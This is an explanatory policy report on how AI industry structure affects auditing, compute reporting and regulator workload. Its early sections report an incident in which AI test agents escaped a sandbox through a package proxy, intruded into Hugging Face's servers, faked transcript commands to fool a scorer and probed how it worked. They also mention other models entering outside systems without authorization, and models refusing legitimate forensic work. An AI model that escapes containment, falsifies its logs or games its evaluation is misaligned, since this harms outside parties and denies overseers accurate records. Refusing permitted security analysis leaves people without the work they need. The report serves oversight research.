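Hugging Face caught the intrusion when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several of them. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to the police. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, it still could not identify the model responsible.

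On the weekend of 18–19 July, OpenAI staff began to see signs that their agents had escaped, according to a Reuters report that Forlini cites, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That may be true, but The Decoder points out that at least a week had passed since the trouble began and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

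### Who could have detected it

| Organization | What it could see | Chance of detecting the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' reasoning, commands and network traffic | Best, and days earlier than anyone else |
| Hugging Face | Activity on its own servers | Good, but it could not tell whose agents they were |
| Modal | Traffic to and from a customer's service | Some, if the traffic looked unusual |
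| JFrog | Almost nothing, since OpenAI ran the software itself | Almost none |
| Government testers | Models that a developer submits, mostly before release | Almost none, because the attack took place inside OpenAI's own test |
| OpenAI's cloud suppliers | How much computing OpenAI used | Very low, since testing is a normal use |

OpenAI also had warnings. It disclosed in its technical report that its agents had used Artifactory to communicate in May, and that they compromised it and caused an outage in early July. OpenAI also concluded in the report that its production guardrails would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check that claim because the report was outside the scope of their work.

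No periodic audit would have caught an attack that lasted a few days. But an auditor could have asked months earlier who watched the agents when OpenAI turned the safeguards off for a test. METR's pilot that spring covered how companies monitored their internal agents. Detection probably depends on continuous monitoring by the developer, with an auditor checking that it stays on.

The breach was one of several. Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorization after getting online from test environments, and Meta has disclosed an incident too. In October the White House's AI task force told developers to report such behaviour, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

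### Whether integrated companies are easier to audit

The argument for integration is that an auditor can sign one confidentiality agreement and then question the people who trained a model, the people who run it and the people who built the product. To examine Cursor's Composer 2 this thoroughly in March, an auditor would have needed the cooperation of Cursor, Fireworks AI and Moonshot, which is in Beijing.

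METR's pilot supports part of this. To judge whether internal agents are dangerous, an examiner needs to see the model, the work it does and how it is monitored, and each of the four companies could provide all three. But METR used the same process for all of them, from Google, which spans four layers, to OpenAI and Anthropic, which span two, and its questions did not depend on who owned the chips or data centers. The pilot was feasible mainly because few companies train frontier models. This is horizontal concentration, and it would help just as much if all of those companies rented their computers.

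METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so its report doesn't show whether the more integrated ones took less work to examine. An agreement that covers everything from chips to product is still an idea. None of the three examinations in the first table covered a developer's chips, data centres, models and applications together.

### What a single company can keep to itself

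The opposing claim is that trade between companies creates records that don't exist when one company does everything. This is true of contracts. Anthropic's partners disclosed deals that its prospectus left out, but Google's chip designers don't need a public contract to supply Google's model developers. The map of the AI industry by Cen and colleagues relies on public documents, so it can include a sale between two companies but will usually miss the same transfer within one company.

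Contracts are still weaker evidence than the claim suggests. Many contracts are private, and suppliers may not pass on what they know about risks, as Reed and colleagues point out. A second set of records is useful only if someone can demand it or its owner has a reason to publish it.

As the victim, Hugging Face had a reason to disclose the attack. Its logs recorded about 17,600 actions by the agents, and it published a detailed timeline on 27 July. The agents had also caused an outage inside OpenAI earlier that month, but it had no outside victim, and the public heard about it only after the breach. If OpenAI had owned Hugging Face, the attack could have remained an internal matter.

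Separate accounts were also useful because each left something out. Hugging Face described the agents' way out of the sandbox only as an unspecified package proxy, which OpenAI later identified as Artifactory. OpenAI had described the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked.

A developer's own logs may be inaccurate. The agents looked for ways to alter their transcripts to fool the scorer, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some faked commands. The faking was small in scale, but an auditor who has only the developer's logs cannot easily rule it out. An auditor who can compare them with another company's logs has a better chance of doing so.

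Specialization also helped Hugging Face analyse the attack. The company first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands. It was not tied to one supplier, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines without having to wait for permission.

### Auditor independence with few clients

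METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees. It does accept large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as testing. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limits on its systems so that they could read the transcripts quickly.

Access matters more than money here. Any company could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it. Companies could remove confidential facts, and METR mentioned a removal only when it thought the fact was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR writes that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But it kept final control of the public report, which it considers an improvement on earlier arrangements that required company approval.

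OpenAI set tighter terms for the breach investigation. It could redact any non-public information, although the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They took no payment, and wrote that they had noted every important redaction. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, which is unfortunate because the delay in noticing it was one of the main questions. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour.

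Auditors make these compromises less because of vertical integration than because they have only a handful of companies to examine and no legal right to enter any of them. An auditor with six clients loses 17 percent of its work when one leaves, if they are equal in size, while an accounting firm with 600 equal clients loses less than 0.2 percent. Mergers between frontier developers would make this worse.

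Financial auditing shows that having many clients is not enough to keep an auditor independent. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. This was under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled Enron depended on its fees much more than the firm as a whole did, and the firm did not survive the scandal.

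Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, the audit firm may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the lead partner must change every five years. The act also created a board that inspects the auditors. In 2023 that board found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it examined, even though the audits are compulsory and the standards are published.

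The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and their factories then polluted less. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, but an auditor chosen and paid by an AI company has the same incentive to pass its client.

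Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the accord includes a board committee, but it has no legal requirement for an audit and no body to inspect the auditors. Having companies hire their auditors could also bring back the dependence on fees that METR has avoided. A company may at least find it harder to walk away quietly from a paid contract.

Government testers don't need fees, but officials asked the American centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. The White House later declined to give key documents about the framework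 to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the more than 40 assessments were any good.

### Reports from compute providers

A regulator could also learn about large training runs from the companies that supply the computers. Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud companies should verify who their customers are, keep records of very large jobs and report them to the government. That January, the US Commerce Department had proposed a narrower rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

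A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York, takes about 13,000 chips for 90 days. That is hard to hide from the provider. Training also tends to keep thousands of connected chips busy at a steady rate, whereas the load from serving a model to users usually rises and falls with the time of day.

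Each cloud provider sees only the computing it supplies, so a developer could use 0.4 × 10²⁶ operations at each of three providers and exceed the threshold without any of them noticing. The regulator would have to add up the reports itself and would need to know which customers belong to the same owner.

The check works best for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rent nearly all their compute from other companies. It works less well for Google, Meta and SpaceX, which own data centres and would be reporting on themselves. Their chip suppliers know roughly how many processors they have, but not what the processors are doing. An owner of 100,000 of the chips in the example could finish a 10²⁶ run in under 12 days, and even an outsider who knew the exact number of chips could not tell whether it had done so. Anthropic's leased sites fall in between, since a landlord knows less than a cloud company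 does.

Two proposals address this gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order required owners of clusters with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, about the size of the cluster in the example, to report each cluster's location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could then collect a sample of chips and check whether the fingerprints match the training record that the developer hands over. This would work in a company's own building, but it requires changes to the chips and the right to inspect them.

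Reporting a customer's chip-hours reveals little about its data but can reveal its plans. Anthropic's suppliers compete with it and already know how much it rents from them. If they had to work out what the chips are for, they would look more closely at a rival's work, and customers with ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as drug companies, might move to a provider abroad. The rule could limit this harm by letting providers report only hours and customer names and having the regulator ask customers about the rest.

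**Reliability.** A provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done, but the real figure may be less than half of that because chips often wait for data. Large scientific simulations could cause false alarms. Training is also harder to recognize than it used to be, because reinforcement learning involves running the model many times to produce practice attempts. When Cursor trained Composer 2, Fireworks AI ran those attempts on separate machines, where they would have looked much like ordinary use.

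Computation is also only a rough guide to danger. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models it had already trained, so even a complete register of training runs would not have revealed it.

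## Forecasts, and a count of companies under four industry structures

A regulator deciding how many people to hire needs to know how many companies it will have to examine. The published forecasts instead count models whose training computation exceeds certain thresholds. They are still useful because AI laws use the same thresholds, and a regulator can roughly estimate the number of companies from the number of models.

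### Two forecasts of models above the thresholds

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of each year through 2028. Their method has four steps.

1. They project the total compute used for AI. One estimate has it growing 3.4 times a year, while the historical trend in training compute is 6.3 times a year. They give the lower figure three times the weight, which comes to about 4.1 times a year.
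2. They assign 40 percent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. The rest goes to running models and to research experiments.
3. They set the largest training run of each year at between 5 and 50 percent of that year's training compute, drawing the figure at random.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total, so models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90 percent. The program draws models of each size until their share runs out, then counts those above each threshold.

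They ran the program 1,000 times. The table gives the median, with the range that contains 90 percent of the runs in brackets.

| By the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

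Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, their performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then projects how many notable models will be released each year and distributes them across smaller sizes based on past patterns, adjusting for how many cluster near the top. A model counts as notable if it is, for example, the best on a recognized benchmark, highly cited or widely used.

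| Epoch AI's scenarios | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

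The aggressive scenario is hard to believe. It needs about 700 gigawatts of electricity for training in 2030, while Epoch AI expects all AI data centres together to have around 100 gigawatts that year. Epoch AI had already halved the cost of the largest cluster in this scenario because the first version needed even more power.

The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, at 24 and about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they used separate data. They then diverge, with Epoch AI's median reaching 80 such models by 2028 and Kumar and Manning's reaching 47 at the end of 2027.

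Both groups tested their methods on past years. Kumar and Manning's ranges contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but they fitted their method to data that includes those years. Epoch AI ran a harder test, using only data up to 2022 to predict 2024, and missed by about 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, it missed by 8.5.

Kumar and Manning's headline range is probably too low for the EU's threshold, because the database leaves out many smaller models. When they corrected for this by giving smaller models a much larger share of the compute, the median number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 rose from 165 to 359. Changing the weights on the two growth rates moved the median only between 150 and 195. They also report identical results for two other tests, down to the last digit, so one set is almost certainly a copying mistake.

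### Why the number near the frontier stays level

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs get bigger. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with ranges from 6 to 35.

The arithmetic shows why growth drops out. Call the year's training compute T and the largest run's share of it s, so the largest run uses s × T. Models within a factor of ten of it get 0.9 × T between them. A typical model in that group is about 0.32 times the size of the largest, so

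number of models near the frontier ≈ (0.9 × T) ÷ (0.32 × s × T) ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

T cancels, so the number of models near the frontier depends only on s, the share of the compute that the largest run takes. There is room for about 56 such models if that share is 5 percent, and for five or six if it is 50 percent.

So the forecast of 14 to 16 depends on an assumption about horizontal concentration, as Kumar and Manning acknowledge. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5 percent, up to twenty can. The largest run's share was 46 percent in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and about 10 percent in 2024. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the frontier, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff by then, and xAI is now part of SpaceX.

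Recent spending also suggests that the leaders' share isn't shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the computing power of all AI chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold. This comparison is loose because it sets growth in dollars against growth in computing power.

### Checking the forecasts against 2026

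Nobody has published a full count for late 2026. The latest version of Epoch AI's named list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP stops in mid-2025. It has 33 models, plus 22 more that Epoch AI thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. Kumar and Manning's medians are 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, and the midpoint, 34, is very close to Epoch AI's 33. However, 30 of the models were already known when Kumar and Manning's paper came out in April 2025, so the comparison tests only a few months of forecasting.

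Even this list relies partly on estimates. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute.

There is less evidence for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months. This is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 32 additional models during the year.

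The forecasts do worse for the largest training runs. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In its median scenario, the compute used by the largest run grows 4.6 times a year. Starting from Grok 3, which used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, the largest run would now use roughly 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times as much as the largest publicly known run. Either the biggest runs have grown much more slowly or the labs have stopped publishing the figures. Secrecy probably explains much of the gap, since Epoch AI had noticed developers disclosing less even before it made the forecast. A regulator that relied on public information would therefore struggle to apply any threshold above 10²⁶ FLOP.

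### From models to companies

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers. More than half are from OpenAI (eight), Google (six) and Anthropic (five). Twelve is within the range of 5 to 15 companies that the EU code of practice's drafters expected its strictest tier to cover.

The forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 is a running total, so it includes models that their makers will have withdrawn by then. The median forecast adds about 34 new models in 2028. These would come from about 11 companies if each released three, or about six companies if each released six. The 14 to 16 models a year near the frontier would come from five to eight companies if each released two or three.

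These conversions are crude because nobody has forecast the number of developers directly. Epoch AI lists it as work still to do.

The forecasts also miss much of what a specialized industry would produce. Epoch AI counts models that share a base as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it are a single entry. By that rule, Cursor's Composer 2 and its base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, also count as one, even though Cursor probably did about three-quarters of the training. Kumar and Manning don't count adapted models either. As downstream modifiers do more of the training, these forecasts will fall further below the number of companies with a legal duty.

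### Four structures

The forecasts don't count companies, so this section does so for four simple industry structures. Let N be the number of separately owned companies and H the number of supplier links between them. Information about a model can get lost at each link. All the inputs are illustrative. The 47 developers match the OECD's count for April 2026, but the 400 modifiers are a guess.

**Six integrated companies** each design their own chips, run their own data centres and train their own models. N is 6 and H is 0.

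In the **few specialists** structure, three chip designers sell to four cloud companies, which rent computing to six developers. Each cloud company buys from two chip designers (8 links), and each developer rents from two cloud companies (12 links). The total is 13 companies (N) and 20 links (H).

**Many specialists.** Three chip designers sell to ten cloud providers, which rent computing power to 47 developers, and 400 other companies modify the developers' models. Each cloud provider and developer has two suppliers (20 and 94 links), and each modifier has one (400 links). This gives 460 companies (N) and 514 links (H).

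**Two national industries.** Two countries each have their own copy of the "few specialists" industry and don't trade with each other. Together they have 26 companies (N) and 40 links (H), but each country's regulator can reach only its own 13 companies and 20 links.

Now suppose a regulator can make 40 audits a year and shares them equally.

| Structure | N | H | Companies within reach | Time between audits of one company |
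|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six integrated companies | 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 weeks |
| Few specialists | 13 | 20 | 13 | 4 months |
| Many specialists | 460 | 514 | 460 | 11.5 years |
| Two national industries | 26 | 40 | 13 | 4 months at home, never abroad |

In an industry of many specialists, the wait between visits is more than twice as long as the four or five years the FDA takes between visits to a foreign drug plant. A modifier that replaced its model every four months would release about 34 models during that wait.

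Forty audits a year is optimistic. The American government's testing centre has averaged only about two assessments a month, each of a single model rather than a whole company. At that rate, assessing all 460 companies once would take 19 years. The European unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If one audit takes three people four months, the unit could do 36 a year, provided its staff did nothing else. Auditing all 460 companies every year would take 460 people.

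A sensible regulator would audit some companies more often than others. In an industry of many specialists, it might audit the chip designers, the cloud providers and the six leading developers every year. That would use 19 audits and leave 21 for the other 441 companies, so each of those would be audited about once in 21 years. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a small company that modifies models can do, for instance by removing the safeguards from a strong open-weight model.

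### What the count leaves out

Counting companies makes the integrated industry look easier to audit than it is, because auditing a company that spans three layers takes more work than auditing a cloud provider. Suppose each layer inside a company takes one unit of work, and checking a supplier link takes a quarter of a unit. The six integrated companies then need 6 × 3 = 18 units. The few specialists need 13 for the companies and 5 for the links, which is also 18. The exact tie depends on the quarter-unit figure, which is invented, but no plausible figure would put these two structures far apart. The many specialists need at least 588 units.

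No real company fits the integrated case perfectly either. Google designs its own chips, but TSMC makes them. Adding one foundry that all six companies use raises N to 7 and H to 6. Anthropic rents from at least four cloud suppliers. If every developer in the few-specialists case did the same, H would rise from 20 to 32 while N stayed at 13. Renting from several suppliers protects a developer from hold-up and gives an overseer more places to check.

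The structures also leave out companies that sell an application without altering the model inside it. There could be thousands of these companies under any of the four.

The case of two national industries is the least realistic as described. National industries do trade, as Cursor did when it built on a Chinese model, and a regulator can claim authority over foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU does. But Chinese developers have so far disclosed little under the EU's rules. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, found only one of the training-data summaries required by the EU's AI Act from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent or Huawei.

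An international body could narrow this gap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading an initiative to create a body that would monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU backs it. The US government opposes international regulation. If neither the United States nor China joined willingly, the body would have few frontier developers to monitor.

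### Changing the legal definition

An overseer has to examine only the companies the law covers. The next table gives the number of companies within one regulator's reach under four definitions, each wider than the one above it. It assumes that six developers pass the frontier threshold in each regulator's territory.

| Whom the law covers | Six integrated | Few specialists | Many specialists | Two national industries |
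|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All developers of general-purpose models | 6 | 6 | 47 | 6 |
| Those developers and every modifier | 6 | 6 | 447 | 6 |
| All of these, clouds and chip designers | 6 | 13 | 460 | 13 |

The effect of industry structure on the number of companies covered depends on the law's definition, and the effect of the definition depends on structure. If the law covers only frontier developers, structure makes no difference to the count. If it covers everyone, going from six integrated companies to many specialists multiplies the count by 77. The definition hardly matters when the industry has few companies, but when it has many, broadening the definition raises the count from 6 to 460.

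Lawmakers can change a definition much faster than anyone can change an industry, though. If only 5 percent of the 400 modifiers exceeded the EU's cutoff of a third of the original training compute, the EU would oversee 67 developers and modifiers instead of 447, but it would never look at the other 380.

Raising the EU's systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would also have cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, based on Kumar and Manning's medians. The Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

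A moving threshold would keep the workload steady, but the regulator would have to know the size of the largest training run, which labs increasingly keep secret. A model would also drop out of the rules whenever somebody trained a much larger one, without becoming any safer. Epoch AI's database uses a simpler moving definition, counting a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by compute when it was released.

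The number of models also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that at least 324 models had passed 10²³ FLOP, the EU's rough marker for a general-purpose model. Fifteen months later, AIAL found 39 training summaries and thought another 20 were missing, for a total of 59. Much of the difference comes from models that nobody sells in Europe and from older ones that have until 2027 to comply. Some of it comes from how companies group their models. AIAL found that Google covers a whole family of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate documents for models in the same family.

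### Indicators to watch

The proposed date for scoring the question of how many layers the leading developers own is the end of 2028. Before then, several publicly available numbers should help distinguish the four structures. The cutoffs in the last column are judgments, and they are useful only if nobody changes them later.

| Date | Indicator | Latest value | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
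| April 2027 | Developers selling language models, if the OECD repeats its count | 47 (April 2026) | Above 70 suggests many specialists, below 35 suggests either structure with few companies |
| June 2027 | Whether SpaceX has given notice on Anthropic's compute | Notice possible from January 2027 | Notice suggests integrated companies that keep compute for themselves |
| August 2027 | Chinese providers with a training summary in the EU | 1 (August 2026) | Still below 3 suggests two national industries |
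| August 2027 | Anthropic's half-year spending on its own property and equipment | $482 million (first half of 2026) | Above a quarter of its compute spending suggests integration |
| October 2027 | Lag of open-weight models in cyberattack skills | 6–7 months (October 2026) | Under 3 months suggests many specialists, over 12 suggests few |
| Early 2028 | Five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute, for the end of 2027 | 71% (end of 2025) | Above 80% rules out many independent clouds, below 60% suggests them |

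The hyperscalers in the last row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI put their share at 63 percent in early 2024, so at the same pace they would reach about 80 percent by the end of 2027. A share above that trend would mean compute is concentrating faster than it has been.

Some figures that get a lot of attention are poor indicators of which structure is winning. New York's register of large frontier developers could list six companies under any of the four. Sales of Google's AI chips are also a poor indicator. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the quarter before. But Broadcom's total doesn't distinguish chips that Google installs for its own models, which is vertical integration, from chips that Anthropic leases, which is closer to specialization.

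Distinguishing six integrated companies from a few specialists requires looking at Anthropic's property spending as well as the hyperscalers' share, since OpenAI and Anthropic could be renting from the same five companies in either case. If the share passes 80 percent and Anthropic still owns almost no property, the industry is closer to a few specialists. If Anthropic starts buying its own data centres, or one of its cloud suppliers buys Anthropic, the industry is closer to six integrated companies.
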